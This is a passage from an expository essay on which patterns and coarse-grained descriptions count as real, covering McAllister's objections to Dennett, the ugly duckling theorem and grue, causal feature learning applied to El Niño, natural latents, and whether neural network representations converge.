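James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter definition in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007) to limit the number of real patterns and to stop a pattern's reality from depending on an observer's tolerance for noise. In their definition, which McAllister quotes, a real pattern must be projectible, so it has to support predictions about cases nobody has yet observed. Some model must also encode it with less logical depth than the bit map. (Logical depth is roughly the time that the shortest program for some data takes to produce them.) Finally, the pattern must not be redundant, meaning that no physically possible device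 could make the same predictions by using another real pattern with less logical depth.

The last clause excludes some artificial objects, such as a pair made up of any two distant gliders. The pair moves predictably, but we can predict everything it does from the separate gliders, so we don't need to add such pairs to our list of real things.

McAllister objects that the clause allows only one real pattern in any set of data, but one of his own examples suggests this is too strong. The sea surface is about 20 kilometres further from the Earth's centre at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth rotates. It is also some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because mass is unevenly distributed inside the Earth, and 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, because of factors such as currents and water density. Nobody could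 predict the difference at Panama from the bulge at the equator, so the bulge doesn't make that difference redundant. Jones's and Brown's patterns can also both satisfy the clause, because Jones's doesn't predict the errors that Brown's does, and Brown's takes more work to use.

He also objects to the words "physically possible", because using them means relying on current physics to decide which structures exist. This is a fair criticism of a test meant to assume nothing, but Ladyman and Ross don't intend theirs to, because they think metaphysics should be based on science.

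Tyler Millhouse, a philosopher of science, adds a different requirement. According to the Santa Fe Institute, he worries that people too easily read patterns into complex systems such as brains, and he gives the example of researchers who scanned a dead salmon. His criterion is how hard it is to interpret a system as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program can translate the system's states into those of a model of the pattern.

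Suppose we want to interpret a clock as playing chess. We could write a table that matches 10:01 with the first move of a game, 10:02 with the second, and so on. But the table would need an entry for every move, and we would have to write a new table for every game, so the chess moves would come from the table rather than the clock. For the chess computer in the Game of Life, a fixed rule about which gliders stand for which symbols would work for all games.

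Interpretation also matters when two models make the same predictions. Two chess programs could choose the same moves by different calculations, so we can't tell from the moves alone which one a machine is running. If there is a short translation from the machine's internal states to the steps of only one program, we have a reason to think the machine is running that program. But Millhouse's criterion gives degrees of fit, so someone still has to decide how long a translation can be.

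### McAllister's argument

According to McAllister, a test of whether a pattern is real can't assume in advance which structures the world contains, and it can't depend on our choices, such as a rule that noise must be below 10 per cent. He argues that the proposed tests fail, and concludes that all patterns have an equal claim to reflect structures in the world.

His argument starts from the mathematical fact that any set of data is the sum of any pattern we choose and a remainder. If the data are 5, 7, 9, 11 and the pattern is 3, 1, 4, 1, the remainder is 2, 6, 5, 10. We could do the same with any other four numbers, so we learn nothing about the sea by finding 3, 1, 4, 1 in measurements of sea level in this way. Only the remainder depends on the measurements, so any evidence must come from how well the pattern fits.

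McAllister then considers projectibility, and calls a pattern projectible if it fits new data with no more noise than it fitted the old data. A pattern that fits the new data less well is still present in them, but with more noise, so he thinks calling it unreal means choosing an arbitrary noise level.

He is right that a figure like 25 per cent has no special status. But Dennett asks only for predictions better than chance, and chance is not an arbitrary level. Suppose a program looks for a repeating block of ten symbols in 100 tosses of a fair coin. The best block will be wrong for only about 38 of the tosses, because the program chose it to fit them. On the next 100 tosses it will be wrong for about 50, which is no better than guessing. Dennett's bars, with a quarter of the dots wrong, would still be wrong about a quarter of the time on new dots. We need a threshold only when the data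 are limited and we have to decide whether, say, an error rate of 48 per cent is better than chance. That threshold is for accepting evidence, and our choice of it doesn't affect whether the pattern is real.

McAllister also imagines a final data set containing every observation ever made. Nothing would be left to predict, and he says the order in which we made our predictions could not affect what exists. Compression could still distinguish the two patterns. If the block is wrong for 38 of the 100 tosses, recording the errors takes about 96 bits and the block itself takes 10. The total of 106 bits is more than the 100 needed to copy out the tosses.

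His argument against using compression as the test is more interesting. Suppose a structure in the world causes pattern P, while nothing causes pattern Q. In one experiment, P compresses the data best. We then change the other causes, which changes the noise around P, until Q compresses the data best. The structure that causes P is still there, but the test now selects Q.

This shows that compression can miss a pattern with a real cause. Dennett could accept that, since the same thing happens in the picture whose noise hides the bars. He also made similar bars by a quite different process, gradually sharpening a blurred pattern, and argued that it can be reasonable to describe both sets of pictures the same way. For him, a real pattern doesn't have to match the process that produced it, whereas McAllister asks which patterns correspond to structures in the world.

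The argument is less convincing as a way to make a bogus pattern pass. If we choose the other causes so that Q appears in the data, then those causes produce Q, so Q is no longer a pattern that nothing produces. Q could also appear by luck, but this is unlikely if Q saves many bits. For random data, a code fixed in advance has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of saving 20 bits.

### If every pattern has a cause

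McAllister also has a positive argument that all patterns are real. The world causes the whole of any data set, so he infers that something in the world must cause each part of it, including what we call noise. For example, astronomers studying starlight used to ignore the marks that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere left in their measurements. In 2005 Elizabeth Griffin used these marks to study how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

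The example shows that the remainder can be worth keeping, but it doesn't support the wider claim. Ozone absorbs light at particular wavelengths, so its marks recur in measurements of different stars. Astronomers had no use for this pattern, but it is projectible rather than arbitrary.

The inference from the whole to its parts also fails. If someone pays £10 into an empty bank account, the payment causes the whole balance. We can write that balance as £1,000 minus £990, but nobody paid in £1,000. McAllister could reply that the £10 payment, together with our choice of sum, accounts for both numbers. But then every pattern in the sea-level data has the same cause, which is everything that affects the sea, and calling a pattern real no longer distinguishes it from any other.

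We can make finer distinctions by asking what would change the pattern. If the Earth rotated faster, its equatorial bulge would be larger. There is usually no comparable way to change an arbitrary component of the data without changing the rest. This is close to Woodward's account of causes as things we could intervene on. McAllister could object that experiments only produce more data, which we can again divide up as we like, but he would still have to explain why the bulge changes with the rotation and an arbitrary component does not.

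McAllister suspects that there are as many structures as patterns, but he allows that one structure might cause many patterns.

### Choosing patterns for a purpose

Even if no test can show which patterns are real, scientists can choose patterns that suit their purposes. McAllister accepts this and says they usually choose a mathematical form, such as a straight line, and a level of noise. *Understanding Patterns In Nature* (2021), a dissertation about biology, also defends a pragmatic approach, because patterns have different roles in different kinds of research. An engineer working on the Panama Canal needs to know the difference of 0.2 metres but can ignore the bulge at the equator.

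But the purpose doesn't determine whether a pattern will serve it, just as asking whether a bridge can carry ten tonnes doesn't determine whether it can. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman discusses the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's definition of a particle as a body small enough that, for the purposes of an investigation, we can neglect the distances between its parts. A planet can be a particle in this sense, but no choice of purpose will make classical mechanics work for electrons.

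A claim such as "this pattern predicts sea level to within a metre" can therefore be objective even though someone chose the one-metre margin. Such a claim doesn't meet McAllister's conditions for a test of what exists, but it is enough for most scientific work. In the University of Arizona's interview *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), Millhouse says many people conclude from the limits of scientific models that all models are useful fictions. He thinks information theory can help explain how we can still learn about reality from imperfect models.

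### Evidence from other measurements and other levels

Millhouse, Stephen Petersen and Don Ross edited *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), the MIT Press book that contains McAllister's chapter. Dennett had planned to reply to each chapter but died before he could. Chapters by Ladyman and the philosopher of physics David Wallace suggest ways to go beyond a single set of data.

Ladyman argues that scientists accept an object as real when independent kinds of measurement agree about it. Geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain the history of rocks and fossils, and scientists accepted the theory after studies of magnetism on the ocean floor. The mathematician Henri Poincaré accepted that atoms exist after several quite different methods gave matching counts of them. Ladyman thinks the Game of Life is a misleading example, because we can identify gliders only from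 the cells, whereas many kinds of measurement detect temperature.

Comparing data from different instruments helps identify accidental patterns, since a pattern that fits one instrument's readings by luck is unlikely to fit another's. Agreement can still mislead if the instruments share a fault. McAllister mentions agreement between data sets as another possible test, but refers readers to his earlier papers for his criticisms of it.

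Wallace has used Dennett's idea in physics for over twenty years. In *Decoherence and Ontology* (2011), he concedes that almost any arrangement of atoms might count as some sort of pattern, so he requires theories that include the pattern to be useful for explanation and prediction. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) concludes that temperature is as real as it is useful, and uses algorithmic information theory to define useful patterns.

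Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, asks what the word "real" adds, since a scientist who uses a pattern without calling it real does the same work. He suggests looking at the mathematics instead. In a box of atoms, certain large-scale variables approximately follow the equations of fluid dynamics, so we can calculate how they change without tracking the other variables. This follows from the equations for the atoms and doesn't depend on what anybody finds useful. Usefulness matters when we put the mathematics into words, for example when we decide whether to treat mass or density as more basic.

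Wallace is describing an approximate form of closure. This gives a search an objective target, but some useless variables also pass it, as they do any test of closure.

### Ranking patterns automatically

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, ranks models of the 16 symbols 0110111001101110 by how well they compress them. He uses minimum description length, which adds the bits needed to encode a model's errors to the length of the model itself. For simplicity, he leaves out the length of the word "repeat" and counts one bit per error. The first three models in the table are his. We add two more and also score the models at four bits per error, which is enough to specify which of the 16 symbols is wrong.

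| Model | Length (bits) | Errors | Total at 1 bit per error | Total at 4 bits per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat 01 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 42 |
| repeat 01101111 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| copy all 16 symbols | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| repeat 01101110 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| repeat 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 25 |

Among his three models, repeating 01101111 is best at one bit per error. But his list omits a better model of the same length, repeating 01101110, which reproduces the data exactly. A row of 1s, which ignores the order of the symbols, scores better than even this model at one bit per error, but much worse at four. So the ranking also depends on how many bits the program adds for each error.

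On Dennett's view, such a program should report several patterns with their error rates, because users differ in how much error they can accept. It should also report how long each pattern takes to use, which compression doesn't measure. Brown's pattern will give the shorter description of a long enough series, but Jones might still prefer his own because it is quicker to use.

Ladyman and Ross would have the program test each pattern on new data and remove any whose predictions it could get from another pattern with less work. Millhouse's criterion also counts the length of the translation between the pattern and the system, so a program couldn't score well by hiding the data in a table. Wallace's approach would favour variables that approximately follow laws of their own, even if other patterns described a particular run more briefly.

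If McAllister is right, the patterns at the top of the list are no better evidence of structures in the world than those at the bottom. The user can still choose a pattern from the list for a particular purpose, but should keep the remainder because someone else may need what is in it.

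## Who or what decides which description is relevant?

A program that groups things by similarity needs guidance about which similarities matter. In the 1960s Satosi Watanabe proved that it can't just count the properties things share. If every possible property counts equally, an ugly duckling has exactly as much in common with a swan as two swans have with each other. He called this the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

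### Counting shared properties

A predicate is a description that is true or false of each object, such as "is white". For two swans and a duckling, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 predicates, if we count predicates that are true of the same objects as one.

| The predicate is true of | Do the two swans share it? | Do the first swan and the duckling? | Do the second swan and the duckling? |
|---|---|---|---|
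| nothing | no | no | no |
| the first swan | no | no | no |
| the second swan | no | no | no |
| the duckling | no | no | no |
| both swans | yes | no | no |
| the first swan and the duckling | no | yes | no |
| the second swan and the duckling | no | no | yes |
| all three | yes | yes | yes |

With three objects, every pair shares exactly two predicates, because a predicate that is true of both members can be either true or false of the third object. With n objects, there are n − 2 others, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ predicates. For ten objects, that is 256 out of 1,024.

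In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson measures resemblance by dividing the number of properties that two things share by the number that at least one of them has. In the table, each pair shares two properties, and each member of the pair has two that the other lacks, so the resemblance is 2/6, or one third, for every pair.

Blumson argues against many versions of the idea that we should exclude artificial predicates, such as "is the first swan or the duckling", and count only genuine properties. If we count only the properties that something actually has, the resemblance is still one third for every pair. If we count only the most specific properties, no two different things share any, so the resemblance is always zero. He proposes weighting properties by how natural or important they are.

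If "is a swan" counts five times as much as any other predicate in the table, the resemblance between the swans rises to 6/10, and the resemblance between either swan and the duckling falls to 2/10. If we instead gave the extra weight to a predicate that is true of the second swan and the duckling, such as "lives on this pond", those two would be the most alike.

The theorem also applies to the pump's three states, so states 1 and 2 share as many predicates as states 1 and 3. The lumpability test groups 1 and 2 because its result depends only on where the pump is likely to go next. The maintenance crew would group 1 and 3 because they care only about leaks. Facts about the world might determine the right weights for the predicates if those weights depend on which predicates are natural, but if they depend on which are important, someone has to specify the purpose.

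### Grue and the choice of language

A program could start with a short list of features instead of weighting every predicate, but then the result depends on the list. Suppose the first swan is white and large, the second is white and small, and the duckling is grey and small. If we compare them by colour and size, the first swan and the duckling are the least alike, because they differ in both.

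We can replace "large" with "matched", which is true of anything that is both white and large, or neither. The first swan and the duckling are matched, and the second swan isn't. If we compare them by "white" and "matched", the second swan and the duckling are the least alike. We can't dismiss "matched" just because we defined it using "white" and "large", because someone who started with "white" and "matched" could define "large" as true of anything that is both white and matched, or neither.

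The philosopher Nelson Goodman used a similar trick in 1955 to raise a problem about prediction. *Counterfactuals and Grue* defines a thing as grue if it is either green and observed or blue and unobserved. Every emerald observed so far was both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". The grue hypothesis, however, implies that unobserved emeralds are blue. Nobody believes that, but it is hard to explain why the observations support one hypothesis and not the other.

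"Grue" looks suspicious because its definition mentions observation, but "green" would look suspicious for the same reason to someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue and observed, or green and unobserved). They would have to define "green" as grue and observed, or bleen and unobserved.

The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" pose a problem for minimum description length, because each is shorter in a language that treats its own predicate as basic. More data usually outweighs the effect of changing the language, but here it never does, because an observed emerald is green exactly when it is grue. Both hypotheses therefore fit any record of observations equally well, and the choice of language decides between them.

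One of the most popular answers, according to Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, is that an observed emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but it would not have been grue. This is a good reason to prefer "green" if we already know what gives emeralds their colour. But a program with only the record of observed emeralds has no data on unobserved ones, so someone would have to give it that background knowledge. (Watanabe later proved a general theorem, in *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.)

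The same problem arises for causal descriptions. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) builds on a proof by Peter Spirtes that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, which suggests that neither set is the correct one. For example, in the linear system from the discussion of dynamical independence, x and y influence each other, but their sum and difference do not.

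Eberhardt asks how far possible interventions, or a preference for simpler causal systems, could help us choose. In this example simplicity favours the sum and the difference. But suppose x and y are the temperatures of two rooms, each with its own heater. Each heater directly changes only one temperature but changes both the sum and the difference, so anyone who controls the heaters has a reason to prefer x and y.

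### Naming the target

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, makes the choice of relevance explicit. The user supplies the data, X, and names the variable to predict, Y. The method then looks for a summary of X, called T, that minimises

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y).

The term I(X; T) is the number of bits the summary keeps about the data, and I(T; Y) is the number of bits it carries about the target. The user also sets β, the number of bits of storage that one bit of information about the target is worth.

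The pump example shows how much depends on the target. The table lists how much information each two-group summary of the pump's present state carries about each of three possible targets, when the pump's three states are equally common.

| Summary | Leaking now | Leaking at the next step | In state 3 at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {3} | 0.252 | 0.100 | 0.113 |
| {1, 3}, {2} | 0.918 | 0.113 | 0.030 |
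| {2, 3}, {1} | 0.252 | 0.002 | 0.030 |
| all three states | 0.918 | 0.145 | 0.113 |

Someone who wants to forecast state 3 loses nothing by pairing states 1 and 2. The pairing of 1 and 3 isn't closed, but it is the best of the three for someone who wants to know about leaks, now or at the next step.

The value of β matters too. Suppose the target is a leak at the next step and we consider only these groupings. If β is below about 8, the best summary lumps all three states together, because the forecast isn't worth the storage. Between about 8 and 21, the best summary is whether the pump is leaking now. Above that, it is best to keep all three states. (The full method also allows summaries that assign a state to a group at random with some probability, which would change these thresholds.)

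Several other methods involve similar choices, but less explicitly. If X is the whole past, Y is the whole future and β is very large, the smallest summary is the set of causal states that Shalizi and Moore use to define macrostates. Koch-Janusz and Ringel used the distant environment as the target when they coarse-grained their lattices.

### El Niño from wind and water

Causal feature learning also needs a target, but it groups inputs by their effects. Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona developed it for problems such as finding which features of an image affect a large set of neurons. Two detailed inputs, x₁ and x₂, belong to the same group if setting X to either of them gives the same probabilities for the output:

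P(y | set X to x₁) = P(y | set X to x₂) for every output y.

The method also groups outputs, putting two in the same group if they are equally probable whatever value we set X to. The input groups define the cause macrovariable, and the output groups define the effect macrovariable.

When researchers have only observations, they replace the probabilities under intervention with ordinary conditional probabilities. Chalupka and his colleagues proved that the causal groups can almost always be formed by merging the resulting observational groups. For example, storms are more common after low barometer readings than after high ones, so the two readings belong to different observational groups. But moving the needle by hand doesn't affect the weather, so they belong to the same causal group. Observations can therefore give too many groups, and experiments can show which ones to merge.

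Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) applied the method to the Pacific in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*. Winds near the equator usually push surface water westward, and cold water rises off South America to replace it. During El Niño this circulation weakens and the eastern Pacific becomes unusually warm, while La Niña brings the opposite changes.

The researchers used 13,140 pairs of maps from 1979 to 2014. Each pair had one map of wind and one of sea temperature, both with 9 × 55 grid points. They trained a neural network to predict the temperature map from the wind map, and sorted the wind maps into four groups with similar predictions. To estimate roughly how probable each temperature map was with each wind group, they measured how close it was to other temperature maps that had occurred with that group. They used these measurements to sort the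 temperature maps into four groups.

They never told the program when El Niño had occurred, but one of the temperature groups matched El Niño and another matched La Niña. Climate scientists often define El Niño by the temperature in a part of the Pacific called Niño 3.4. The usual threshold is 0.5°C above normal, or 1.5°C for a strong event. About 75 per cent of the maps in the El Niño group passed the 0.5°C threshold. The paper gives two figures for the 1.5°C threshold, over 50 per cent and about 25 per cent. In the La Niña group, about 85 per cent passed the corresponding 0.5°C threshold and 50 per cent the 1.5°C one. The El Niño group occurred only when the wind near the equator was unusually westerly, and in about a quarter of those cases.

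Chalupka and colleagues also tried an ordinary clustering method, which groups maps that look alike. It never identified the two phenomena more precisely than their own method, even with 16 groups. When they shuffled the dates so that winds were no longer paired with the right temperatures, none of the groups contained a significant proportion of El Niño maps. This is good evidence that the relation between wind and temperature is what distinguishes El Niño in these data. The number of groups mattered less. Two or three were too few, but with more, up to 16, the program still found El Niño and La Niña and mostly subdivided them.

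However, the researchers had already made several choices about relevance:

- the equatorial band of the Pacific, from 10° south to 10° north
- wind and sea temperature as the quantities to compare
- wind as the input and temperature as the output
- weekly averages, with no delay between the two maps
- four groups of each kind of map

Chalupka and colleagues say that the program had no prior information about El Niño except the restriction to the equatorial Pacific. That understates the help it had, because climate scientists also knew which pair of quantities to examine. A program with worldwide maps of fifty quantities would have had a much harder problem.

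The causal interpretation is also uncertain, as the researchers acknowledge. The data are observational, and wind and sea temperature affect each other. The researchers' theorem about merging groups covers only systems without such feedback. The program also compares average predictions instead of full probabilities. If one wind led equally often to 2°C of warming and 2°C of cooling, the program would treat it like a wind that had no effect.

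### Does relevance depend on the observer?

In the 1990s, Eric Bonabeau and Jean-Louis Dessalles defined emergence relative to an observer, who has detectors for certain patterns. Under their definition, something emerges when a detector allows the observer to give a simpler description. For example, a Game of Life board of 100 × 100 cells might be empty except for one glider. Specifying which five cells are alive takes about 60 bits. An observer who can recognise gliders needs only about 17 bits, for the glider's position, heading and phase. For an observer without a glider detector, nothing has emerged on the same board.

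In *Neutral Emergence and Coarse Graining Cellular Automata*, Weeks (2010) also treats emergence as relative, and concludes that some emergent models are more useful than others but none is the correct one. For example, he coarse-grains rule 140 to two different rules. Under rule 140, each run of black cells shrinks from the right until only its leftmost cell remains, and that cell stays black forever.

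Suppose we divide the row into blocks of two cells and record whether each block is completely black. These records follow rule 136, under which runs shrink from the right until they disappear. If we instead record whether each block is white on the left and black on the right, the records follow rule 204, under which nothing changes. Both descriptions are exact, but one tracks how the runs shrink and the other tracks some of the cells that survive, so we can't choose between them without knowing which someone wants to follow. Weeks therefore looks for ways to direct the search towards behaviour that interests the user.

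*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* makes the same point using category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them. It defines emergence as an improvement in a chosen attribute under a permitted coarse-graining. One example takes irregular 81-cornered polygons and averages each set of nine neighbouring corners to produce nine-cornered polygons. The attribute is symmetry, which the paper measures by how far a polygon is from perfect rotational symmetry and from perfect mirror symmetry.

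| Polygon | Distance from rotational symmetry | Distance from mirror symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| More uniform | falls from 1.652 to 0.826 | falls from 0.546 to 0.076 |
| Less uniform | rises from 7.163 to 7.843 | falls from 0.531 to 0.042 |

Symmetry emerges in both polygons if only mirror symmetry matters, but only in the more uniform one if both distances have to fall. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* therefore recommends justifying the attribute before looking for a coarse-graining that improves it. Otherwise, researchers could choose a description they like and then find a measure on which it scores well.

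But the same paper points out that the verdict is not subjective once someone has chosen the attribute and the permitted coarse-grainings, because anyone can repeat the calculation. Shalizi and Moore take the same view of macrostates. Rule 140, for example, has both of its coarse-grainings whether or not anyone is interested in them.

I think this removes most of the disagreement, since Weeks could accept that each of his models is objectively right or wrong about the behaviour it describes. What remains is whether the world makes some targets better than others. (Supporters of natural latents hope to find variables that different observers would share, without naming a target for each of them.)

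### What makes a variable good?

Woodward (2015) assumes in *The Problem of Variable Choice* that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis, and he defends criteria for choosing among them within his interventionist account. The choice matters because many methods of causal inference lead to different conclusions when researchers describe the same system with different variables.

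Interventionists also avoid groupings that leave an intervention without a definite effect, but whether a grouping does this can depend on the target. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong proposes that an intervention is well-defined only if the effect of interest is well-defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify it. "Put the pump in state 1 or 3" is ambiguous if we want to know whether the pump will leak at the next step, since the probability is 0.3 from one state and 0.1 from the other. The same instruction is clear if we only want to know whether the pump is leaking now.

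Woodward has also argued that higher-level causes sometimes give better explanations because they are proportional to their effects. Franklin-Hall (2016) challenges this argument in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*. Yablo's example of a pigeon that pecks at anything red shows why the choice of variables causes trouble. Proportionality should favour redness over scarletness as the cause of the pecking. But if the variable has only two values, scarlet and blue, the pigeon pecks at one and not the other, so this variable is also proportional to the pecking.

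One reply is that a variable must always have exactly one of its values, and a crimson triangle is neither scarlet nor blue. This rules out a variable with only the values "scarlet" and "blue" if crimson triangles are among the possibilities, but not otherwise. If an experimenter owns just two triangles, one scarlet and one blue, those values cover everything the pigeon will see. So whoever applies the criterion must also decide which possibilities to consider, just as the user of a search must decide which data to collect.

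### Could a search find the purpose too?

A program could search for the target as well as the summary, but it would need a way to score targets. Suppose it looks for the feature of the pump's next state that is most predictable from its present state. The complete next state is the best target if we score targets by the number of bits the program can predict, which is 0.201 in this case. If we instead score them by the fraction of the target's uncertainty that it can predict, the best target is whether the pump will leak, with 16 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the complete next state.

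The second score selects what the maintenance crew care about only because of the numbers in the table. If the pump caught fire in state 3, nobody would want to ignore that state just because leaks are slightly easier to forecast. In the two-chamber gas, the second score would select whether the count is odd or even, as predictive efficiency does.

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* reaches a similar conclusion about optimisation in general. Looking for the best coarse-graining replaces an arbitrary choice with a shared rule, but a coarse-graining is still best only for a given attribute under given constraints. There may also be several equally good coarse-grainings, or none that improves on the original description.

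Evolution gives animals purposes that nobody chose for them. A frog that can't tell flies from pebbles will starve, so natural selection favours frogs that can. A simulation could produce purposes in the same way without its designer listing them, but the designer would still have to decide what the simulated creatures can eat and what lets them reproduce. In nature no person makes these choices, but the resulting purposes are the frog's, and a biologist who studies frogs may need a different description of flies.

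Moving the choice can still be useful, because people often find it easier to state a general purpose than the variables that serve it. The pump's owner could ask the program to minimise the cost of running the pump, without mentioning leaks. With records of costs, the program might discover that leaks account for most of them and that state 2 therefore needs its own group. It might also find an expensive fault that the crew had never thought of. But if the records include the price of water and omit the damage to the flat downstairs, the program will treat a leak that floods the neighbours like any other leak.

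## Do different learners arrive at the same descriptions?

Observers with different purposes often arrive at the same descriptions, even though we would expect their descriptions to differ if relevance depends on purpose. For instance, babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, infer that babies must mostly work out what a word could refer to before they hear it.

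John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, explains such agreement with the natural abstraction hypothesis. He holds that most details of a physical system have no effect far away, so a short summary can capture those that do. He therefore expects many kinds of learner, human or artificial, to come to use roughly the same summaries as concepts. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also kept the variables that matter at a distance, but they had to build that criterion into their program. Wentworth expects learners to find such variables without it. If he is right, emergence depends less on the observer than Weeks thinks.

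### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell turn part of this idea into mathematics. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. They call a latent variable Λ natural over two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

- mediation: I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0, so the parts are independent once we know Λ
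- redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, so either part alone determines Λ

Suppose a box holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 30 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Someone takes out a coin and flips it in two batches of 100. If the first batch is mostly heads, we should expect the same of the second. But once we know which kind of coin it is, the first batch doesn't help us predict the second, so the kind of coin satisfies mediation. It also very nearly satisfies redundancy, because either batch alone leaves less than 0.0002 bits of uncertainty about the kind. A batch of only ten flips would leave 0.32 bits.

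Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. The complete list of flips satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because nobody can work out the second batch from the first. A variable that never changes satisfies redundancy but not mediation, because it explains nothing.

The conditions are harder to satisfy if the bias could be anything from 0 to 1. The exact bias satisfies mediation, but no finite batch determines it. If we instead record only which tenth of the range the bias falls in, each batch of 1,000 flips leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the tenth, and the two batches share about 1 bit that the tenth doesn't explain. Longer batches don't solve the problem, because they also share finer information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell treat the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent, but by their own definition the approximation is rather loose.

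Some systems have no exact natural latent. Suppose it rains on half of all days in each of two towns, and the towns have the same weather 70 per cent of the time. Neither town's weather determines the other's, so the only exactly redundant variable is a constant, which can't explain why their weather matches more than half the time. An exact natural latent exists only if each part determines the same shared variable and the parts are independent given that variable.

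The main physical example is a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, the details of distant chunks are roughly independent. The parts can also be one system at two different times. In the four-state process from the discussion of causal emergence, whether the system is in state 4 is an exact natural latent between one step and the next.

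But the result depends on how we divide the world into parts. For example, the parts of the two-chamber gas with 100 molecules could be its microstate now and its microstate a thousand steps later. These microstates share almost no information except whether the number of molecules on the left is odd or even, which either microstate determines exactly. The natural latent is therefore this parity, the same useless variable that several other criteria selected.

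### Translating one learner's variable into another's

Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, have different models of the same two parts of the world. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his turns out to be. They make three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob divide the observations into the same two parts.
- They assign the same probabilities to everything they could observe in those parts.
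- Each learner's latent variable satisfies mediation.

Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

The "if" half holds because each part determines Alice's variable, so the parts share that information. Bob's variable accounts for everything the parts share, so it must contain that information too. For the "only if" half, Bob could use either the first part or the second as his latent variable, since both satisfy mediation. Alice's variable must therefore be recoverable from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition. For example, if Bob memorises only the first batch of flips, he can still work out which kind of coin it was.

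The theorem also covers approximate cases. If Bob's variable misses mediation by ε₁ bits, and each part leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then

H(Alice's variable | Bob's variable) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Bob's variable is the exact bias of a coin, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and Alice's is whether most of the first 1,000 flips landed heads. Knowing a second batch of 1,000 flips leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, so knowing the bias can leave at most about 0.12 bits (the actual figure is about 0.04). The upper bound gets looser as the number of parts grows, so they recommend grouping many observations into a few large parts.

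The theorem's assumptions exclude some of the hardest disagreements. Someone who expects unobserved emeralds to be grue makes different predictions from someone who expects them to be green, so the theorem doesn't apply to these two people. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, not that anyone can find it. If Bob stores the kind of coin in encrypted form, his variable still determines Alice's, but she may never be able to decrypt it.

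The theorem also doesn't imply that learners will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect that they will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so it should suit a system that has to predict one part of the world from another with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so it should suit a system that can't rely on any single input. Whether trained networks behave this way has to be tested experimentally.

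### How similar are the representations of trained networks?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the world that produces them corresponds to what is outside the cave.

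A layer of a network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, which we can treat as a point in space. The coordinates in one network don't correspond to those in another, so Huh and colleagues compared which points are close together. They used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures in a vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten pictures. The score is the fraction that matched, averaged over all the pictures. They reported the highest score among all pairs of layers.

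Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. At that score, an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with 0.1 for neighbours chosen at random. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different neural networks might come to represent data in similar ways. Fewer representations work for many tasks than work for only a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. The paper also proves that representations converge in an idealised world where every sensor records each event in its own code without losing information. In that world, certain learners place two observations close together if they occur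 together more often than chance, and these frequencies are the same in every code. The proof does not cover real pictures and captions, because captions leave out much of what a picture shows and no picture can convey a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech".

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a related theorem. If two kinds of data depict the same world, and the training pairs in each relate the same states of that world, the learned representations are the same except for a rotation. The paper also reports that a text encoder with 109 million parameters aligned with vision better than language models 660 times larger, so how a network is trained can matter more than its size. Others have looked for convergence beyond images and text, such as in networks that predict the results of actions (*Platonic Representation Hypothesis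 on World Models*, 2026).

### Corrections for chance and for small samples

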